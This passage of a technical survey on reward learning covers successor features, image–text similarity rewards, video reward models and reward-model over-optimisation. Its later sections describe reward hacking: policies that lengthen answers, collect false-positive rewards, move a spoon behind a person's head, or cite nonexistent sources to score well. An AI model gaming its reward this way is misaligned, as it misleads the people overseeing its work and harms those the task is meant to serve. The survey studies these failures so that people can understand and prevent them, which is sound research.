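*PsiPhi-Learning* avoids designed tasks by starting from the behaviour of many agents with different, unknown goals, such as the drivers around a self-driving car. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, give every agent its own ψ and w but a common φ, and reverse the usual order of learning. They first fit each agent's ψ and w so that exp(ψ(s, a) · w) explains its actions. Then they look for features that make the recursion hold:

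φ(s, a) ≈ ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)

Setting everything to zero would satisfy this equation but would make all actions equally likely, so the first stage rules it out unless the agents' behaviour is random.

Demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. The simplest example has one agent and w = 1, so that ψ is the value Q and φ is the reward. Suppose the agent goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, after which the episode ends. Values of 1 and 0 explain this, and so do values of 6 and 5. The final rewards are then either (1, 0) or (6, 5), and in the second case the reward one step earlier is lower by 5γ, which keeps the value at that step the same. Filos and colleagues prove that their method finds features that explain the demonstrations up to changes of this kind, known as potential shaping. The maximum-entropy model with hand-written features had the same ambiguity, and learning φ does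 not remove it.

The learning agent also has its own reward. It trains the shared φ to predict that reward, which partly constrains φ, and applies generalised policy improvement over its own policy and those of the other agents. It can reuse the others' behaviour when their goals are partly similar to its own, and otherwise falls back on ordinary reinforcement learning. Filos and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, a traffic simulator and a video game, and report faster learning than without demonstrations. The shared features need to span only the goals that the observed agents and the learner had, so a goal that none of them pursued could easily lie outside that span.

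### Behaviour foundation models

A behaviour foundation model learns a large family of policies from broad data before anybody specifies a task, and the task then determines which one to use. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta et al., 2024) uses forward–backward representations to imitate a demonstration in seconds, without further reinforcement learning.

One way to do this follows from the formula for z. If the reward of a state is the ratio of how often the expert visits it to how often it appears in the training data, then E[r(s′)B(s′)] is the average of B over the states in the demonstration, and selecting a policy only requires computing that average.

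This shortcut doesn't ensure that the policy matches the expert's feature expectations. Suppose the expert spends 60% of its time in one room and 40% in another, and the training data cover both equally. The rewards are then 1.2 and 0.8, and a policy that maximises them stays in the first room forever. The same models can also be used to find the z whose policy matches the expert's feature expectations, which avoids this problem but requires a search.

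Tirinzoni and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), trained a model of this type for a simulated human body. They added a second network that pushes the policies towards recorded human movements. The model then has to cover a narrower, more useful range of behaviours, but the set of rewards that z can distinguish doesn't grow.

### Preferences that depend on what comes next

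Successor features are also useful when the data are comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where each clip ends. A clip of a car speeding towards a wall includes no penalty yet, while a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape includes the penalty for the scrape. The first clip therefore has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

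Their alternative is regret. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of acting optimally from a state. The probability of preferring a clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own. For example, let the speeding car start at a value of 10, earn 0 and end at a value of 2, for a regret of 8. The other car starts at 2, loses 1 and ends at 3, for a regret of 0. The total-reward model predicts that people choose the speeding car 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts that they almost never do.

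V* depends on the reward being learned, so computing it exactly for every candidate w would mean solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step of the fit. Knox and colleagues instead compute ψ once for a collection of policies and approximate V* by the highest ψ · w in the collection. This approximation can be too low if the collection contains no good policy for that w, but it is never too high if the successor features are exact.

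The reward is still linear in w, but the log-odds of a preference are not, because the best policy in the collection changes with w. The standard errors for a linear head therefore apply at most within a range of w where the same policies remain the best.

To test the idea, 50 people gave 1,812 preferences about a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The regret model predicted held-out preferences with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model, and with 181 or more, both always did. The designer specified the features, and the participants had learned the van's costs and earnings beforehand, so the experiment tests the model of how people choose separately from the problem of learning φ.

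Regret can also distinguish between some reward functions that total reward cannot. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons of total reward between clips of equal length unchanged, but the van now receives 1 per step and does best by never arriving. The regret model predicts different preferences for the two reward functions.

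For a standard language-model reward model, the two theories coincide. Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same starting state, adding a token is deterministic, and no reward follows the end. V* at the start therefore cancels, V* at the end is zero, and only the difference in reward remains. The theories can differ when people compare unfinished work, such as two partial solutions to a problem, where a person may prefer the one that looks more likely to succeed.

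## Rewards computed as similarity between image and text embeddings

So far, every weight vector has come from demonstrations, comparisons or observed rewards. A weight vector can also come from a written sentence. To train a simulated robot to kneel, for example, one might write "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward at each moment would measure how well the current image of the robot matches that description.

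### A sentence as the weight vector

Contrastive image–text models measure how well an image matches a text. The best known is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues published in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and both output vectors of the same length. Training uses captioned images and moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then compare any image with any sentence.

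Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this comparison as the whole reward. Let h be the embedding of the current image and u the embedding of the task description. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (u · h)/(‖u‖ ‖h‖) = g · s, where g = u/‖u‖ and s = h/‖h‖

This is w · φ again. The feature map φ gives the normalised image embedding s, and the weight vector w is the normalised text embedding g. Both have length 1, so the reward lies between −1 and 1. (It isn't linear in h itself, because of the division by h's length.)

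Only the wording of the sentence ties this w to the task's actual goal. There are no demonstrations or comparisons to check it against, so the standard errors and posterior samples used for fitted heads cannot be computed. The user can also choose only weight vectors that the text network produces for some sentence, which are a narrower set than the span of the features. If the right weights were −g, the user would have to find a sentence whose embedding points in that direction.

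Sentences with similar embeddings must give similar rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an image's scores under two sentence embeddings g and g′ differ by at most ‖g − g′‖, which equals √(2 − 2g · g′). If the embeddings of "pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block" had a cosine similarity of 0.99, an image's scores for the two sentences could differ by at most about 0.14.

### Subtracting a baseline

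An image of a humanoid robot matches most of the description "a humanoid robot kneeling" whether or not the robot kneels. Suppose the goal text has embedding g = (0.6, 0.8) and a baseline text, "a humanoid robot", has embedding b = (0.8, 0.6). An image whose embedding equals g scores 1.00, and one whose embedding equals b scores 0.96. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent that always kneels collects a total discounted reward of 20, and one that never kneels collects 19.2.

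One remedy is to use the normalised difference between the text embeddings, d = (g − b)/‖g − b‖ = (−0.71, 0.71), as the weight vector. The reward is still linear, but whatever the two texts have in common cancels, and the two images score +0.14 and −0.14. One can also subtract the embedding of the episode's first image from the current image's embedding. This shifts every reward in the episode by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best from a given start, provided all episodes have the same length.

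Rocamonde and colleagues use the baseline differently, in what they call goal-baseline regularisation:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength. To see when this is linear, split s − g into a part along d and a part at right angles to it. The mixture keeps the first part and multiplies the second by 1 − α. Because s and g have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2g · s, and the formula becomes

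R(s) = (1 − α)² (g · s) + α(2 − α) [1 − ½ (d · (s − g))²]

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the reward is a weighted average of the plain cosine and a term containing a square. The reward is linear only at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the second term has three quarters of the weight.

The next table compares the three rewards, with a third coordinate for the background of the image.

| Image | Embedding | Cosine | Difference of texts | Regularised, α = 1 |
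|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| At the baseline | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | −0.14 | 0.96 |
| At the goal, odd background | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Beyond the goal | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The plain cosine scores the kneeling robot in front of an odd background below the standing one. Both remedies correct this, but they differ on the last image, which is further from the baseline than the goal text is. The linear difference gives it by far the highest score of the four, because a linear reward has no target along d and keeps increasing in that direction. The regularised reward gives it the lowest, because the squared term penalises overshooting.

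The square also means that value no longer equals w · μ, because a policy's average embedding no longer determines its average reward. Adding all products of two entries of s to the features would restore this equality, but an embedding of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 such products.

### Videos and fine-tuned encoders

A single image can't show how a robot got where it is, so RoboCLIP (Sontakke and colleagues, 2023) embeds the video of a whole run. At the end, it computes one cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of either a text or a demonstration video. The reward is linear in the embedding of the run and, like a language-model reward, is computed once, on the finished product. When the comparison is with a demonstration video, w does come from behaviour. Rocamonde and colleagues remark that RoboCLIP's results with text alone were only basic.

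Other methods adapt the encoders to the environment. MineCLIP (2022) is a version of CLIP that Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on Minecraft videos and text. Agents received its score in addition to the true success signal wherever the game could supply one. LIV (2023), a representation for robotics, was trained on videos of people working in kitchens. FuRL (2024) fine-tunes during the agent's training and runs a second policy that explores, so that the agent depends less on a faulty reward. φ stays fixed for the agent if fine-tuning ends before the agent starts to learn, but in FuRL it keeps changing, as it does in Successor Feature Matching.

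### What worked in 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues began with two standard control problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the plain cosine was highest with the pole upright, and agents learned the task. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and no agent learned. After the researchers added realistic textures to the hill and the car, agents reached the top every time for most values of α.

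The CartPole experiment had to be run without the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. With that rule, any reward that is always positive trains the agent to keep the pole up, because longer episodes earn more. Cosine similarity, like a fitted reward, has an arbitrary zero point, which matters whenever the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight tasks, each specified by the first sentence the researchers tried. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits, 64% for putting its hands on its hips, and 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing its arms. One of the authors judged the videos, and the rates are for whichever of four training runs had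 the highest CLIP reward.

The robot's success at kneeling depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. With the original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Colours don't affect the physics or whether a robot is kneeling, so changing them could affect the success rate only through φ.

Only the largest public CLIP model succeeded at kneeling, while three smaller ones all had a success rate of 0%. Reward quality, as measured by EPIC distance, still improved smoothly with model size. For rewards of this kind, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and human labels of which images show the goal. It is 0 for perfect correlation and 0.71 for none. Regularisation also reduced this distance for kneeling, especially with the small models, and most intermediate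 values of α did better than 0 or 1. However, regularisation didn't make the three failed tasks succeed.

Rocamonde and colleagues' claim that the quality of the resulting policy depends entirely on ρ can't be right in general, because ρ is an average over a collection of images, while the policy seeks the image with the highest score. For example, if half of 1,000 images show the goal, and the rescaled scores are 1 for each goal image, 2 for one failure and 0 for the rest, ρ is still 0.99, but a policy that can reach that failure will go there.

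In the same year, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on a yes-or-no version of the score. They compared the image with the goal and with a fixed set of other tasks, and turned the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(g · s/τ) / Σ exp(g′ · s/τ)

The sum runs over the goal and the other tasks, and τ is a positive constant. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0. With only one alternative, p is the logistic function of (g − b) · s/τ. In the example with two texts and τ = 0.01, p is 0.98 for the image at the goal and 0.02 for the image at the baseline, so a tiny difference in cosine similarity produces a large difference in p. Even with only one alternative, the threshold makes the reward non-linear in s.

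Baumli and colleagues tested this in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and on an emulated Android phone where it opens apps. The agents never received the true reward, but it rose along with the CLIP reward throughout training, though it stayed somewhat lower. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget. As model size increased from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the rewards again became more accurate and the agents performed better.

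The wording of the prompt made a noticeable difference on the phone. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", presumably because internet captions describe what an image shows and seldom give commands. Since the sentence's embedding is the weight vector w, rewording the sentence is a way of fitting w by hand. If someone chooses the wording by how well the agents did, this fitting also uses true outcomes.

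### False positives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported less favourable results in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They tested similarity rewards on three harder problems with rare true rewards: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; and Minigrid, where the agent carries out a sequence of instructions. They broke each task into written steps and fine-tuned the encoders on expert play. They used two rewards: Pixl2R, which scores the current image, and ELLM−, which compares the instruction with changes along the agent's trajectory.

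They first altered correctly matched pairs of trajectories and instructions. They put "do not" in front of the instruction, played the trajectory backwards, swapped two steps in either the trajectory or the instruction but not both, or removed a step. The trajectory no longer fulfilled the instruction in any of the altered pairs, but the similarity stayed high.

These tests reveal faults in different places. Adding "do not" to an instruction doesn't change the trajectory, so the text network must have returned nearly the same w for opposite instructions. A better weight vector may well exist in the span, but the text network doesn't produce it from the sentence. Playing a trajectory backwards doesn't change w, so the features are at fault in that test.

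When each reward is computed from a single image, the undiscounted sum of g · s over a run is the same whatever order the images come in, regardless of the encoder. Suppose the agent should switch off a machine and then repair it. No choice of w can penalise repairing it first unless the images themselves show what happened earlier.

The agents trained on these rewards did badly. DEIR in the table is a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which ignores the instructions altogether.

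| Reward added to the true one | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The agent performed worse with either similarity reward than with no extra reward, although in Montezuma the difference for ELLM− is negligible. Huang and colleagues blame false positives, meaning rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. In Montezuma, the agent collected rewards across large areas of the room, including for falling off cliffs. To check that false positives do more harm than missed rewards, they built an artificial reward using perfect knowledge of the game and introduced each kind of error. Removing some correct rewards reduced the agent's performance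 less than adding small false ones in parts of the map. They acknowledge that tasks as long and unforgiving as these may exaggerate the harm.

Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and gives less for instructions that the agent seems to fulfil all the time. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of correctly matched pairs will pass. This limits missed rewards but not rewards for wrong trajectories, which they say are the more serious error. The results in the last two rows of the table are correspondingly mixed. The combination clearly helps in Montezuma, adds little to DEIR in Minigrid, and does worse than plain training in Crafter.

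Poor spatial reasoning is the least well measured of the known weaknesses. Rocamonde and colleagues name it as a cause of their failures, and two of their three unsuccessful poses differ from ordinary standing only in the position of the arms. The third pose, standing on one leg, is weaker evidence because the humanoid has round feet and may be unable to balance that way.

### Which classic guarantee could apply

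Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching feature expectations could apply to one version of the method, similarity to a demonstration. Let v_E be the normalised embedding of the demonstration video and v that of one of the policy's runs. Because both have length 1,

‖v − v_E‖² = 2 − 2 v · v_E

so a higher cosine always means a smaller distance. If the policy's runs have an average cosine of c with the demonstration, their mean embedding μ lies within √(2 − 2c) of v_E. For c = 0.98 this is 0.2. The policy's average score then differs from the demonstration's by at most 0.2 under every weight vector of length 1, including the unknown true one. Maximising this particular reward is therefore a way of matching, and the usual objection to maximising a single w doesn't apply.

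The calculation is no longer useful when the target is a sentence. The text embedding isn't the embedding of any behaviour, so being close to it doesn't mean being close to an expert. Getting close may not even be possible. If the best video reached a cosine of only 0.3 with the sentence, the bound would be 1.18, when scores can differ by at most 2.

A frozen encoder satisfies the first of the guarantee's four conditions, that the features stay fixed. The third, that μ is measured for the policy in question, can be met by recording the policy and embedding the videos. The second condition, that the true reward lies in the span of the features, fails first. The reversed trajectories show that it fails before anyone has trained a policy.

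A failed task doesn't prove that the span is too small. When the humanoid didn't learn to cross its arms, the image embedding may have lacked the information, or the sentence may have given the wrong w. Fitting a linear head to images labelled as crossed or uncrossed would help distinguish these explanations. If the head separated new images well, the sentence gave the wrong w. Rocamonde and colleagues had human labels for goal and non-goal images, but used them only to compute the EPIC distance.

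### Trained video reward models and judges

Most newer reward models for robots process the instruction and the images together before computing a score. CLIP's image network receives only the image, so it has to compress everything that any task might need into one vector, and the instruction affects the score only through the final dot product. If a network processes both together, its embedding can represent whether a specific block is on a specific plate.

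*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps frozen image and text encoders but replaces the cosine with a small network that takes the image sequence and the instruction as input. The network is trained to predict progress through a demonstration, from 0 to 1, and to predict 0 when the video and instruction don't match. Because demonstrations rarely contain failures, the researchers also played parts of them backwards and trained the network to predict falling progress there. On 17 simulated tasks not used in training, they report better rewards than those from RoboCLIP and LIV, even when LIV was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The improvement over the methods they compared, which included a generative judge, ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the measure.

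By early 2026 the usual starting point for a reward model was a complete vision-language model, which can watch a video and answer questions about it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 such models on grading 2,831 robot episodes from 1 to 5. No model did well on every kind of task. Two models that the researchers had trained for this grading, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general models. In separate simulations, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it, so accuracy on recorded episodes is at least a useful guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

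In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict progress and also to choose the better of two attempts. The model has 4 billion parameters, uses small non-linear networks as heads, and learned from over a million robot and human videos. On videos from robots and rooms that were new to it, they measured how well final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. GVL, which shows a general model shuffled frames and asks about progress, scored 0.19 with GPT-5 mini. ReWiND's network scored 0.01 after training on the same videos as Robometer, so its success in simulation didn't carry over.

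The only similarity model in the Robometer experiments is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. It was used to find relevant clips in a collection of recordings, and Robometer found more of them than SigLIP did on all five tasks.

Generative judges also produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter judge answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting a run as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 removed many of these errors on 40 hand-labelled runs. This remedy is much the same as using a high threshold for cosine similarity.

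The broadest comparison, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reviews 114 methods, including RoboCLIP, LIV and the cosine reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. None of the 27 computes reward as the similarity between image and text embeddings, so the method has no current score on this benchmark. A much larger contrastive model than those of 2023 might do better than the old results suggest, but the method's absence indicates that researchers no longer consider it a serious competitor.

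The table shows some of the results. The first column of numbers is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful runs. The second is Kendall's τ for final scores. The third is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, for detecting when a robot loses progress.

| Evaluator | Follows time | Ranks attempts (τ) | Notices setbacks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
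| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.305 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The last three are general-purpose models that received a whole video's frames in order. They rank attempts better than the specialised reward models, whereas the Robometer tests found the reverse with older general-purpose models and a different prompting method. The prompting method matters a great deal, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 0.601 here but only 0.271 when it has to judge shuffled frames by the GVL method.

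The first column means little by itself, because the clock in the first row gets a perfect score without using the video. Even the best evaluator scores poorly in the third column, and the weaknesses resemble those of the cosine rewards. Evaluators detect a dropped object fairly easily, but they often miss one placed neatly in the wrong spot, because it looks like progress.

The evaluators also still depend on the camera view. Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none had a way to indicate that the view was insufficient. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the evaluators that compare two images at a time still indicated progress.

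## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

Tests of a reward model usually use existing videos or responses. A policy trained on the score produces new ones, and training moves it towards those that score highest. A reward model can therefore rank nearly all recorded examples correctly and still lead to bad behaviour, because training favours the responses that the reward model overrates.

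### Matching features and maximising a score

Abbeel and Ng's method trains a policy to match the expert's feature expectations, so the policy does nearly as well as the expert under every weight vector of length at most 1. Reward-model training instead fits one weight vector, and the policy is optimised for the reward that vector defines. If the vector is wrong, the policy has no guarantee of doing nearly as well as the expert under the correct one.

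Suppose every response has two features, quality and length, and people care only about quality. The true weights are (1, 0), but the fitted ones are (0.7, 0.3). A typical response from the starting model has features (1, 1) and scores 1.0. The policy can write longer responses, but each extra unit of length lowers quality by 0.1. Each unit therefore raises the score by 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23, so training keeps making responses longer. After five extra units, the response has features (0.5, 6). It scores 2.15, more than twice as much as before, but its true value has halved. After ten, the score is 3.3 and the quality is zero.

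If the policy's average features are kept within a distance of 0.5 of (1, 1), the matching bound limits its loss to 0.5 under any weights of length 1, including the true ones. In this example the policy loses only 0.05, because it reaches the distance limit at about (0.95, 1.5). The constraint works even if nobody knows which weight is wrong, but it also limits any gain to 0.5.

### How far a divergence penalty replaces matching

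Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the score instead of constraining average features. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the starting model π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the policy generates for prompts x. It is zero if the two models are identical.

A small divergence does limit how far the features can move. If no two embeddings are further apart than D, Pinsker's inequality gives

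‖μ − μ_ref‖ ≤ D √(KL/2)

With D = 10, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.5 requires a divergence of at most 0.005. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of n responses, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 2 this is 0.19, which already allows a distance of 3.1. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and the bound on the distance is larger than D, so it rules nothing out. The penalty therefore guarantees matching only when it is so strong that the policy hardly changes.

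The guarantee would also be weaker, because the policy would be guaranteed to perform only about as well as the starting model it stays near, instead of about as well as an expert it matches.

For a linear head, one can calculate how far each feature moves under the penalty. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If the features are normally distributed under the starting model, with covariance matrix Σ, this shifts their mean by Σw/β. Suppose quality and length are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The shift is then (0.175, 1.2)/β. Length shifts about seven times as far as quality, although its weight is less than half as large, because the starting model's responses already vary a lot in length, so shifting it adds little divergence.

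### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

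Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling

d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Both curves rise and then fall, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. For illustration, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses per prompt, and is back at zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with up to 60,000 responses, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points.

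Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score began to fall later. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

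The linear calculation helps explain the shape of the curves. With normally distributed features, the divergence is wᵀΣw/(2β²), so d and the shift in each feature's average are both proportional to 1/β. A true reward that is linear in the same features therefore changes linearly with d. Its line may be flatter than the score's, or even slope downwards, but it can't rise and then fall. A curve that turns down shows that the features are far from normally distributed or that the true reward is not linear in them over the whole range. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute part of the gap to errors that behave like random noise, which flatten the line, and the downturn mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

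These measurements used GPT-3 models and a gold standard that was itself a reward model, so the constants are not a reliable guide to where a current model would peak. The shape of the curve has held up in one later test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods like direct preference optimisation, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. These methods over-optimise even though they train no separate reward model, so the problem is not limited to linear heads.

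*UMM-RM* (2025) still describes reward hacking as most likely when the reward model is small or has little data, which agrees with the older curves. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still saw responses grow longer when they trained policies on an unedited reward model, though one can't tell from word counts where on such a curve a policy is.

### Missing features

The designer who forgot pedestrians left something that mattered out of the features. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when optimisation makes such an omission worse. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. A robot receives an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

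If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 3, 6, 7), with a true value of 17, and optimises only the first two. It could pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the true value is 20, and it would end at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where it is 14.1. The true value rises at first and then falls, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

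The loss is moderate here because the attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. More exactly, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set for every u. One sufficient set of conditions is that

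- extra units of an attribute become less and less valuable relative to their cost, with the ratio tending to zero;
- both value and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute; and
- the cost of another unit never falls below some positive amount.

The theorem only partly describes language models. Some omitted qualities compete with rewarded ones. For example, in a response of limited length, more reassurance leaves less room for evidence. But other qualities may improve together, and the harm from one bad answer is usually limited. The theorem is best read as describing what can happen when resources are scarce and optimisation is strong.

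A learned embedding can produce the same failure as a forgotten feature if it doesn't separate two things that people value differently, such as accurate and invented detail. Both get the same score, but inventing detail is easier than getting it right. Matching feature expectations doesn't guarantee anything about the omitted quality either, but unlike maximising the score, it creates no pressure to sacrifice that quality. The theorem covers any continuous objective that increases with its attributes, so replacing the linear head with a more flexible one would not avoid the problem.

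### Correlated features

A reward can also depend on a feature that correlates with the right one in the training data but has no value of its own. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons, then trained some policies on these learned rewards and others on the true ones.

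| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the error was in the reward. In the feeding task's training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so the robot got a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

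A linear version of this example has two explanations. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it, and let the true reward be −|x|.

- If x is the only feature, w = −1 fits every comparison made in front of the face. Behind the head, at x = −0.2, it gives a reward of 0.2, which is better than the 0 for feeding. Comparisons from behind would expose the error, but no single weight on x could correct it.
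- If the features are x and |x|, the true weights are (0, −1). In front of the face the two features are equal, so any weights that add up to −1 fit perfectly. The shortest such vector is (−0.5, −0.5), which gives every position behind the mouth the same reward as the mouth itself. A few comparisons from behind would correct it.

The fault is in the embedding φ when x is the only feature, and in the weights w when both features are present. Accuracy on frontal data would be perfect in both cases.

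Tien and colleagues also removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles in the reaching task. Performance on that task improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict performance well, and policies trained on some reward models with over 99% accuracy still performed badly.

For language models, the best-known correlated feature is length. If longer answers in the data were better and the comparisons never varied length separately from quality, the data would not determine the weight on length, as in the case with both features. But length can also gain weight when the data are plentiful and varied. Suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the embedding records quality with a random error of variance 0.64. The best linear prediction of quality from recorded quality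 and length gives them weights of 0.54 and 0.23, the same 7 to 3 ratio as in the fitted head above.

The reward head gives weight to length here because length contains information about quality that the embedding has lost. The weights are the best possible for this kind of comparison data, so more of the same data would only confirm them. They become wrong when a policy makes answers longer without making them better, because length then stops correlating with quality.

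Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this with human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but optimisation doubled the length of the policy's summaries, which also copied longer passages from the original post. When the policy was instead optimised for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details is less likely to contradict its source.

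### When the embedding stops meaning what it meant

A hand-written collision feature follows the same rule in every state. With a learned embedding, we know at most that a direction correlated with some quality on texts like those used in training. The network still computes the same vector for the same text, so φ is a fixed function. But an optimised policy produces different texts, and on these the direction may correlate with something else.

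For example, suppose that one direction of the embedding has the value 1 for responses that cite sources, and that all the sources in the training data exist. A policy then learns to cite plausible works that don't exist, and the value is still 1. The weight on that direction may have been exactly right for the training data, with a tiny standard error, and it is now wrong. Even matching can fail, because the policy could have exactly the expert's average embedding while inventing its references. Abbeel and Ng's second condition, that the true reward lies in the span of the features, has to hold on the responses that the policy actually writes. This failure is much less of a concern with features that a designer defined explicitly. (The false positives of image–text rewards are partly the same failure with images.)

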